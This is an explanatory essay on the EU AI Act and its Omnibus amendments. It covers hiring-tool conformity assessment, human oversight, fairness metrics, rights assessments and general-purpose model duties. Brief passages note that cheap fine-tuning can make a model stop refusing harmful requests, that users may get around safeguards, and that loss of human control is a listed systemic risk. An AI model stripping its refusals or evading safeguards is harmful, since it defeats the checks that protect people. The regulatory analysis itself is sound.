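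Product law sometimes lets a manufacturer skip assessment by a notified body if it follows harmonised standards. The AI Omnibus keeps that option for products containing high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer also applies standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. To ease the shortage of assessors, the text in the Official Journal of the European Union also allows notified bodies approved under the product laws to assess AI if they have the expertise. These bodies must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

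The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, in which it takes responsibility for compliance. It adds the CE mark, which can be digital for software, and registers itself and the tool in the EU database. If it later makes a substantial modification, it must repeat the assessment. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance, or if it alters the tool's purpose. Replacing the language model inside the ranking tool could easily qualify. The provider therefore needs to know when its supplier changes the model, and Article 25 requires a written agreement between them on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply.

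### Can a seller be trusted to assess its own product?

The objection to internal control is that the firm deciding whether the ranking tool is good enough loses money if it isn't. The firm chooses the metrics and thresholds and judges what risk is acceptable, and no one outside the firm has to check the tool before it ranks applicants.

The late standards make this worse. As the first three rows of the table show, if there are no standards or common specifications, a biometric system must go to a notified body, but the ranking tool needs no outside check. Its provider would then assess the tool against its own reading of "appropriate", which is when a second opinion would be most useful.

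Defenders of self-assessment argue that market surveillance authorities can still check a company's work by demanding the documentation and the training and test data, and even the source code if everything else has proved insufficient. If the company has made a false declaration, the authorities can find the signed document. Defenders also argue that if every hiring tool, exam marker and credit model needed a certificate, the few available assessors would become a bottleneck, and hardly any of them have experience with recruitment. They add that outside assessors depend on fees from the firms they assess, so formal independence does not guarantee a strict check, and that third-party certification has a mixed record in other industries.

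Under Article 43(6), the Commission can move other listed uses from internal control to the notified-body procedure without a new law. It must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough assessors.

The answer about authorities' powers is the strongest one, but it depends on inspections. A firm has good reason to test honestly if it expects an authority to read its file. Otherwise it can use easier tests, and customers will struggle to notice because the product has the same CE mark either way. The danger is greater for hiring tools than for most goods, because a buyer notices when a lawnmower breaks, but a rejected applicant doesn't know that the software misread the CV. Self-assessment is defensible for these tools if authorities regularly inspect files without waiting for complaints, but without those inspections the CE mark shows little more than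 the seller's own approval.

### The employer's duties

Once the supermarket chain starts using the tool, it has its own duties under Article 26. It must follow the instructions and monitor how the tool performs. If it controls the input, it must ensure the input is relevant and sufficiently representative, so it should not use warehouse job descriptions to rank cashiers. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to assess them. Before using such a system on its own staff, for instance to choose whom to promote, it must inform them and their representatives. Certain deployers, mainly public bodies, must also assess a system's effects on people's rights before first using it.

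The chain must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The provider shares this duty. Under Article 14, it must build the tool so that those people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. For remote biometric identification, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but a single recruiter may act on a ranking.

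### Whether human oversight works

The case for human oversight assumes that a recruiter will notice when the tool is wrong. Recent experiments give reason to doubt it.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to screen CVs for 16 occupations, with or without advice from a simulated AI. Without advice, or with advice that favoured no racial group, participants chose equally qualified candidates of different races at equal rates. When the advice favoured one group, participants did too, in up to 90% of cases. Recruiters might have been more careful than the participants, who were not making real hires.

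*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with AI support. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms whose correct category was known, along with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced readers classified 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%.

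Rankings make oversight harder in a way that these experiments don't capture. A recruiter who carefully checks the first 50 of 1,000 ranked applications will never see the excellent cashier in place 700. This kind of oversight can catch a poor candidate ranked too high but not a good candidate ranked too low, which is the more serious mistake for applicants.

Supporters of Article 14 can reply that its stated aim is to deal with risks that persist after the other requirements are met, so a tool with good data and careful testing should leave the recruiter fewer errors to catch. They can also point out that the Act mentions automation bias and requires training. Some evidence suggests that preparation helps. In the Washington experiment, participants who first took a test of their own unconscious associations were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about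 the job. Recruiters without AI discriminate too, so imperfect oversight of a decent tool may still be better than hiring without AI.

These replies support keeping the requirement, but not relying on it. People can be aware of a bias without being able to correct it, and a 13% improvement is small compared with a 90% pull. Changing the tool's design would probably help more than warnings. The tool could hide its score until the recruiter has formed a view, or mix some low-ranked applicants into every shortlist without marking them. The provider could also plant known errors in a trial and count how many the recruiters catch. This would help show whether recruiters disagree with the tool when it matters, whereas an override button shows only that they are allowed to. Article 9 gives some legal basis for such a trial, since the tests before sale must ensure that the product meets all the requirements,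 including that people can oversee it effectively.

### After the sale

Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting and analysing data on how the tool performs in use, following a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The provider might compare rankings across its customers, look at overrides, and check every few months whether accuracy has slipped. Employers hold much of the information and must pass on what is relevant. The AI Omnibus dropped the intended binding template for these plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules start for hiring tools.

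If the provider has reason to think the tool no longer complies, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. An employer that sees signs of a serious risk must stop using the tool and tell the provider and the market surveillance authority.

Article 73 sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The provider must report to the authority as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider may send an incomplete first report and finish it later. It must then investigate, and it must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

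The definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a ranking tool counts even if nobody is injured. In practice, the reporting deadline may never start to run, because discrimination in hiring is usually a pattern across hundreds of decisions that each look ordinary, rather than a single noticeable event like a death or a power cut. The provider will learn of it only if its monitoring plan compares how different groups of applicants fare, or if someone outside the company makes that comparison first.

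## What the Act does about unequal treatment

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias in their data and allows them to use sensitive personal data to find it. Some deployers must assess a system's effects on people's rights before using it, and people can ask for an explanation of a decision afterwards. None of these provisions sets a numerical threshold for fairness.

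### Looking for bias in the data

Article 10 requires the provider of a high-risk system to examine its training, validation and testing data for biases likely to affect health or safety, damage fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The provider must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases.

For the ranking tool, the firm could first count how many women are among the past hires it treats as successes. It could then check whether managers rated women lower for similar work, and look for details that can reveal an applicant's sex. Deleting sex from the data is not enough, because the tool can still pick up on those details. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon's abandoned tool had marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club".

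Article 10 regulates data sets and does not expressly require the provider to compare how many men and women pass the finished screening tool. A careful firm will make this comparison anyway, since it is hard to tell whether a gap in the data matters without looking at the results, but a less careful one could write a long report on its data without doing so.

If a provider develops a system without training a model, the duty covers only the testing data, under the text that the European Parliament and Council amended in July. A firm that builds its ranking tool by writing instructions for a rented language model could argue that it trains nothing and so has only this narrower duty. If that argument succeeded, the firm would have to examine its test CVs, but Article 10 would not require anyone to examine the text the language model was trained on.

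### Using sensitive data to find bias

A provider needs to know the ethnic origin of at least some applicants to find out whether its tool disadvantages a particular ethnic group. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, prohibits the use of data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, among other special categories, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so a provider can compare men with women under the ordinary data protection rules.

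Article 4a of the AI Act makes an exception that lets providers use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act Processing of special categories of personal data* lists six conditions, all of which the provider must meet. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for detecting and correcting the bias. The provider must limit reuse of the sensitive data and protect it, for instance by replacing names with codes. It must also control and document who has access, and it may not pass the data to other parties. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first, and it must record why it needed the data.

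Because of the first condition, a provider should begin with methods that don't require real people's ethnic origin, such as scoring pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the name. This test will not reveal whether a tool marks applicants down for a language course or foreign school that is more common in one ethnic group, because both CVs in a pair list the same courses and schools. To detect that, the provider needs data on real applicants, many of whom will not want to tell a prospective employer's software supplier their ethnic origin.

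The exception originally covered only providers of high-risk systems, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. The AI Omnibus extended it to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The legislators reasoned that bias can also come from how a deployer uses a system, and that systems outside the high-risk list can discriminate too. They gave the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences.

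This means the supermarket chain can now use its applicants' details to test the ranking tool. The ban on passing on the data seems to prevent it from sending their ethnic origin to the software firm for the same purpose. The exception already applies because the Omnibus moved it into a chapter of the Act that is in force, so a provider can use it to prepare for the bias duties of December 2027.

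For everyone except providers of high-risk systems, though, Article 4a is only a permission and does not create "any obligation to conduct such bias detection and correction". An employer has a reason not to test, because a test that finds discrimination also produces a document that a rejected applicant could use in court. Article 4a also creates a privacy risk, since more organisations may now hold information about people's religion or health that they could leak or misuse. The conditions reduce that risk but make testing harder. For example, an employer that has deleted its data after fixing a problem needs new data to check whether the problem has come back.

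### When a gap counts as discrimination

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for cashier jobs, and the tool passes 60 of the men and 42 of the women. The women's pass rate is 70% of the men's (0.42/0.60). The AI Act does not specify whether that gap is acceptable. Article 10 refers to discrimination prohibited under EU law, so the answer has to come from equality law.

Since 1978, US federal agencies have used a rule of thumb that generally treats a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The tool fails at 0.70, and would have needed to pass 48 women to reach 0.80. The rule doesn't decide a case by itself, because an employer below four-fifths can still show that the screen is related to the job. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give adverse impact cases low priority, but the order did not change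 the statute under which applicants can sue.

EU law has no equivalent figure. Under the EU's equality directives, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts people of one sex, ethnic origin, religion, age or other protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The employer can defend the criterion by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

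Courts have had to decide case by case how large a disadvantage must be. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), a British case about protection from unfair dismissal, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the requirement of two years' employment. The EU's Court of Justice thought this difference, a ratio of 0.89, did not look considerable on its face. It added that a smaller gap could also be evidence if it persisted over a long period.

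The gap in the cashier example is much larger, and a gap of at least that size would arise by chance in only about one in ninety such samples. A court could well presume discrimination, and the employer would then have to disprove it. If the women scored lower because the tool rewards unbroken employment, the employer would need evidence that unbroken employment predicts good work at a till and that no criterion less harmful to women would do. Lowering the pass mark for women alone could be direct discrimination against men, for which EU law allows few exceptions, so removing the faulty criterion is usually safer.

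A fixed ratio is easy to check, but it can mislead. If the tool passed 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women, the ratio would be 0.67, but the gap could easily be due to chance. If it passed 95% of men and 85% of women, the ratio would be an acceptable 0.89, but women would fail three times as often as men.

A ratio can also hide a disadvantage for people who belong to two groups at once. Suppose there are 100 applicants in each of four groups, and the tool passes 55 majority men, 55 minority men, 55 majority women and 36 minority women. Women's pass rate is 0.83 of men's, and the minority's is 0.83 of the majority's, so both comparisons meet the four-fifths rule. But minority women's pass rate is only 0.65 of everyone else's. This combined disadvantage, or intersectionality, is a main concern of *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025).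 EU case law handles it poorly. In *Parris* (2016), the Court of Justice held that two grounds together cannot establish discrimination if neither does so alone.

### Why no single metric settles the matter

Pass rates take no account of who can do the job. Suppose it were possible to know which applicants were suitable. An evaluator could then measure the tool's mistakes in each group, using four quantities:

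- *p*, the base rate, is the share of a group's applicants who are suitable.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of applicants the tool passes who are suitable.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of suitable applicants whom the tool rejects.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of unsuitable applicants whom the tool passes.

It seems reasonable to want the last three to be equal for every group. A simple identity, which the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out in 2017 while studying scores that predict reoffending, shows why this is usually impossible:

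FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula comes from counting the wrong passes in a group of N applicants. The tool correctly passes p × (1 − FNR) × N of them. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong passes for each correct one. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong passes, and dividing that by the number of unsuitable applicants, (1 − p) × N, gives the false-positive rate.

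So if two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the tool passes no unsuitable applicants or no suitable ones. In the table, PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Suitable (base rate) | 50 (0.5) | 20 (0.2) |
| Suitable and passed | 40 | 16 |
| Suitable but rejected | 10 | 4 |
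| Unsuitable but passed | 10 | 4 |
| Total passed | 50 | 20 |
| False-positive rate | 10/50 = 0.20 | 4/80 = 0.05 |

Both defenders and critics of the tool can support their case with correct calculations. A defender can point out that a pass means the same in both groups, since 80% of those who pass are suitable, and that suitable applicants from either group are equally likely to be rejected. A critic can reply that an unsuitable applicant from group A is four times as likely to pass as one from the other group. Another critic can point out that the ratio of the groups' pass rates is 0.40, half of what the four-fifths rule requires.

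Fixing one of these measures makes another worse. If the tool still passed 16 of group B's 20 suitable applicants, it would have to pass 16 unsuitable ones to raise the group's false-positive rate to 0.20, and half of the group's passes would be unsuitable. To equalise pass rates at 50%, it would have to pass at least 30 unsuitable applicants from group B, because only 20 are suitable.

Which measure matters most depends on whom a mistake harms. A false positive in hiring gives someone an interview they didn't merit, while a false positive from a tool that predicts welfare fraud can subject an innocent person to an investigation. Amsterdam faced conflicts of this kind when it tried to build a fair model for checking welfare applications. When a tool ranks job applicants, the false-negative rate probably matters most to them, because it measures how often capable people lose their chance.

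The base rates may also be wrong. No employer knows who is suitable, so the firm will probably use managers' past ratings. Suppose that half of group B is actually suitable, but the records show only 20% because managers undervalued them. The tool passes 20 people from this group, so it rejects at least 30 of the 50 who could do the job, yet its false-negative rate calculated from the records is still only 0.2.

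The Act lets providers choose their own fairness metric, and they will be tempted to choose one that makes their product look good. A legal threshold for pass rates would give inspectors a number to check, but it would allow a tool that equalises pass rates by selecting unsuitable women, and it would prohibit one whose pass rates differ because the job requires a forklift licence. A better rule would require providers to disclose each group's pass and error rates and how they decided who counted as suitable. New York City already requires employers to publish the ratio of pass rates for hiring tools, without setting a minimum.

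### Assessing the effects on rights before use

Since the effects of a tool depend on where and how people use it, Article 27 requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a high-risk system. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, this duty applies only to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of systems that assess people's creditworthiness or that assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance. A public hospital would have to assess the ranking tool before using it to hire cleaners, but an ordinary private employer like the supermarket chain would not, even though it may hire many more people.

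| Deployer and system | Impact assessment under Article 27 | Explanation under Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Supermarket chain, ranking tool | No | Yes |
| Public hospital, ranking tool | Yes | Yes |
| Bank, consumer credit score | Yes | Yes, unless other EU law already gives the right |
| Public hospital, tumour-detection software | No | No |
| Car insurer, pricing model | No | No |

The deployer must describe how, for how long and how often it will use the system. It must identify the people likely to be affected and the specific risks of harm to them, drawing on the provider's instructions. It must also describe how humans will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if any of these harms occur, including how people can complain. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment or one by the provider.

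The deployer must then send the results to the market surveillance authority, but it doesn't need approval, and Article 27 doesn't forbid it to go ahead after finding a serious risk. It also doesn't have to consult the people affected. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, objects to the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards.

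On 16 November 2026 the Commission opened a draft template for these assessments to public comment until 15 January 2027. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office wrote the template with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). The template turns the items in Article 27 into questions, and a draft explanatory notice covers who must do an assessment, when, and how it relates to the provider's duties. The AI Office also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December to try the template on one of their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final version, which will also become an online tool. The duty to assess begins on 2 December 2027.

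People need guidance on assessing risks to rights. FRA (2025) found that many who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to do this systematically, and that awareness of the different rights remains low. A questionnaire can at least remind a hospital manager to think about age or disability. It could also encourage people to merely fill in boxes, which will be hard to prevent unless the questionnaire requires evidence, such as pass rates in a trial, as well as descriptions.

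The AI Omnibus lets deployers doing an Article 27 assessment reuse relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for risky uses of personal data. This saves work where the two overlap, but it could weaken the Article 27 assessment if a deployer pastes in pages about data security and leaves out who might lose a job. The GDPR assessment also fills part of the gap in Article 27, because a private employer will usually have to do one before using a ranking tool, and it must consider risks to people's rights and freedoms.

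### Asking for an explanation

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out the right of a person affected by a decision to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision is based on the output of a system on the high-risk list, has legal or similarly significant effects and, in the person's own view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not cover critical infrastructure or systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product.

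artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, and the Omnibus did not move it. But no listed system counts as high-risk until December 2027, so a rejected applicant cannot use the right yet. Someone whom an older, exempt tool rejects in 2028 may not be able to use it either, because the exemption covers deployers as well as providers.

The GDPR already entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions, but that right mainly covers decisions made without real human involvement. Article 86 of the AI Act can also cover decisions a recruiter makes after reading a tool's ranking. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and an essay from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc argues that its practical effect may be limited because the GDPR overshadows it. In 2023 the Court of Justice broadened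 the GDPR right by holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning might cover some hiring scores.

BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, wants the explanations to be good enough for people to challenge a decision effectively. They could be good enough to challenge an individual error. An applicant who learns that the tool found no retail experience in her CV can point to the five years it missed. Discrimination is harder to detect from an explanation of one person's result. The employer could truthfully tell a woman in the cashier example that she scored 48 against a pass mark of 55 and that a gap in her CV lowered her score, without revealing that only 42% of women passed.

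### Redress, and the laws outside the Act

Article 86 does not entitle the applicant to a new decision, and the AI Act contains no right to compensation. She can complain to a market surveillance authority, but its job is to make the product comply, which may not help her application. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, cover software, but they compensate only for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a lost job opportunity.

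Critics of the Act's design also argue that product-safety tests are unsuited to rights. A manufacturer can reasonably accept that one lift in a million will jam, but a court would not excuse unlawful discrimination because the employer had treated most women fairly. This contrast is not absolute, since equality law also involves weighing interests when deciding whether a criterion is necessary. The objection about timing is stronger. A provider assesses the ranking tool before sale, but the same tool might produce a ratio of 0.70 at one employer and 0.95 at another with different applicants and jobs, so no test before sale can replace a check on the employer's actual applicants.

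The Act's defenders reply that it was meant to address unequal treatment alongside other laws. Equality law still applies and lets the applicant seek compensation from the employer, and the burden of proof can shift to the employer. The GDPR also still applies, with narrow exceptions such as Article 4a.

Her difficulty is getting enough evidence to start a case. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that EU law did not entitle a rejected applicant to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, although a refusal to disclose anything could count against the employer. The AI Act could help because Article 77 lets public bodies that enforce equality law obtain documents the Act requires, including the provider's technical file, if they need them for their work. The AI Omnibus adds a step by routing their requests through the market surveillance authority, which must ask the provider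 or deployer for the documents where necessary. These bodies keep any power they have under other laws to go directly to a company.

An equality body could therefore get the test results that an applicant cannot, and use them to support a claim under a law that offers her a remedy. This is the strongest answer to the critics, but only if the results exist. If the software firm examined its data without counting who passed, and the supermarket chain never used its permission to test, the file will contain nothing about the 42 women and 60 men.

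## What developers of general-purpose models must do

The language model inside the ranking tool has no single intended purpose, so the Act's method of sorting systems by use doesn't work for it. Legislators therefore gave general-purpose AI models separate rules that apply regardless of use. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must also document the model for authorities and for the firms that build on it. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm.

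These rules began to apply on 2 August 2025. Providers of models released before then generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

### Which models count

The legal definition requires competence at a wide range of distinct tasks but sets no numerical threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers, and the total used in training is the model's training compute.

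The Commission based this figure on eight existing models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Training them took an estimated 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The figure is only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if it was trained with 10^24 operations, while an unusually versatile model trained with fewer than 10^23 can be.

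### What every provider must do

The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out four duties for providers. A provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It must give firms that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own duties under the Act. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting notices from publishers and other rightsholders that forbid data mining of their work. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, using a template that the AI Office issued in July 2025, according to Clifford Chance's *EU AI Act* (2025).

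The second duty matters for unequal treatment because the firm that sells the ranking tool cannot inspect the text its rented language model was trained on, so it depends on what the model's provider tells it. The file that the Act requires for the authorities includes methods for detecting identifiable biases in the data. The minimum information required for downstream firms covers the type and origin of the data and how the provider selected it, but not those methods. The software firm can still argue that it needs to know about bias to understand the model's limitations, but it will have little power to insist if it is a small customer of a very large company.

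Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties and, if they are based outside the EU, from having to appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary, because publishing a model's parameters reveals little about the data it was trained on.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open-source or not |
|---|---|---|---|
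| Documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for downstream firms | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, for providers based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The exemption covers fewer models than are commonly called "open source". The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider must publish the parameters and describe the architecture. As the European Commission interprets the rules, a provider loses the exemption if it forbids commercial use, charges for access or requires companies with many users to get a separate licence. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, a model anyone can download, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a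 separate licence.

### The threshold for systemic risk

The Act classes a model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since these are hard to measure, the law uses the amount of training computation as a proxy. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, it presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total, a hundred times the guideline figure for counting as general-purpose.

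For many language models, a provider can estimate training compute (C) from the number of parameters (P) and the number of tokens (D), the words and word fragments in the training text:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The six comes from the way such models learn. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

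6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is almost four times the threshold. A model of the same size would have crossed it after about 4.1 trillion tokens. The guidelines let providers use any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30%, a margin of error that matters only for models close to the threshold.

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve computing capacity long before they train a large model, so the notice can be due before training starts. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can argue that the model is well behind the most advanced ones, but not that safeguards make a dangerous model harmless, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to meet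 the duties rather than grounds for being exempt from them.

### When a customer modifies a model

Many firms fine-tune a rented or downloaded model, meaning they train it further on their own data. Under the guidelines, such a firm normally becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the Llama model, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. If the software firm trained it on a billion tokens of CVs and job descriptions, it would use about 2.4 × 10^21, less than 0.01% of the original compute. It would remain the provider of the ranking tool but would not become the provider of a new model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a firm that exceeded the threshold would have to document only its own changes. It would also take on the systemic-risk duties if the original model had them.

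The Commission accepts that few modifications now use a third of the original model's training compute. It wanted to spare small firms, and the rule does that well. But the rule is poor at identifying dangerous changes, because someone can use very little compute to train a model to stop refusing harmful requests. The Commission could still treat that person as a provider, since the underlying legal test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, but finding them would be harder.

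### Is training compute a good proxy for danger?

Training compute became a common trigger for regulation because companies can calculate it in advance and, for a long time, models trained with more of it were generally more capable. The Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that thresholds in general give weight to what people can measure, even when they cannot measure the risk itself.

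Compute is becoming a worse proxy for capability as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that pace, a company could have matched the 2024 Llama model two years later with an eighth of the compute, or about 4.7 × 10^24 operations, which is less than half the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for compute thresholds, acknowledges this problem and recommends letting regulators revise the numbers quickly.

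A second weakness is that the threshold does not count computation spent when a model runs. Developers can improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the thresholds it examined, including the EU's, addressed this. It also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on three other ways to build a highly capable model below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, and expanding an existing model.

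The Commission's guidelines close part of this gap by requiring a provider that builds on existing parameters to count the compute that went into them. But the gap largely remains for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. The developer must count the compute used to produce unpublished training examples, but not the compute used to train the large model. A small model could therefore stay below the 10^25 threshold even if the large model was far above it.

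Authorities also depend on what companies tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to verify reported compute or find undisclosed training runs.

Supporters reply that the threshold is only a first filter. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes compute thresholds as a way to flag training runs for audits or risk assessments before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. Errors in a first filter are acceptable if later steps correct them, as the Act allows. A provider can rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*, the law firm's copy of the criteria, lists the model's parameters, data and compute,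 as well as test results and the number of business users.

This reply works better for harmless models above the threshold than for dangerous models below it. A company has every reason to tell the Commission that its model is harmless despite exceeding 10^25, but no reason to report a dangerous model that used 9 × 10^24, so the Commission has to find that model itself. The threshold would be a better filter if combined with capability tests, and Article 51 requires the Commission to add benchmarks and adjust the number when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The number is still 10^25 in the version of the Act in force since July 2026.

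### From four duties to a procedure

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists four additional duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and protect the model and the machines it runs on against attack.

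The law sets out these duties in less than a page. Independent experts turned them into a detailed procedure in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright concern all general-purpose models, while its third chapter, on safety and security, concerns only models with systemic risk. The safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains ten commitments. Suppose a company is preparing a model that is better than its last one at finding flaws in software.

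The company first writes a framework, which is its general plan for managing systemic risk. The plan sets out risk tiers, the safeguards each tier would require, and an estimate of when the company's models will reach the next tier. The company must approve the plan at least two weeks before release, give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, and review it at least once a year.

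**Risk identification.** The company must consider four risks for every model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also search for other systemic risks, including those to public health and fundamental rights. It writes scenarios for each risk, such as a gang with little technical skill using the model to shut down a hospital's computers.

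Discrimination does not fit easily into this step. The Code mentions discrimination as an example of a possible risk and discriminatory bias as a possible source of risk. But a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Weaker models also tend to rank women's CVs lower, so a provider could argue that this bias is outside the definition. The detailed rules for the most capable models therefore mainly address safety, and a job applicant's protection against bias depends far more on the high-risk requirements for the ranking tool.

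**Risk analysis.** The company gathers outside information, tests the model and works out how each scenario could unfold. Its tests must include open-ended exploration, because a fixed set of questions can miss unexpected abilities. The company then estimates the probability and severity of harm. Under the Code, it can express these estimates in numbers or in words such as "moderate" or "critical".

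**Acceptance criteria.** The company compares its test results with its tiers. One tier might be "helps a novice exploit known flaws" and the next "breaks into a defended network unaided". The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model can do. The company must also leave a safety margin, because its tests may not have shown the model's full ability and users may find ways around the safeguards.

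**Mitigation.** If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not proceed. It must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment from the identification step. It could remove hacking guides from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its output, or limit access to vetted security firms. It must also protect the model from theft, including by a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The security commitment does not apply if a more capable model is already free to download, because a thief would gain little.

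**Model report.** By the day of release, the company must normally give the AI Office a report that justifies its decision to release the model and describes the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report includes the test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of input and output from each relevant test, so that officials can judge the results themselves. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days after release, as long as the company has sent an interim version. The Code does not require the company to wait for the AI Office's approval.

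Assessment continues after release. The company must give independent evaluators free access to the model, generally including the version with the fewest safeguards, and may not normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. It must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if something undermines the original justification, as an increase in the computation available when the model runs can do. This kind of computation doesn't count toward the legal threshold, but signatories must consider it once their model exceeds that threshold.

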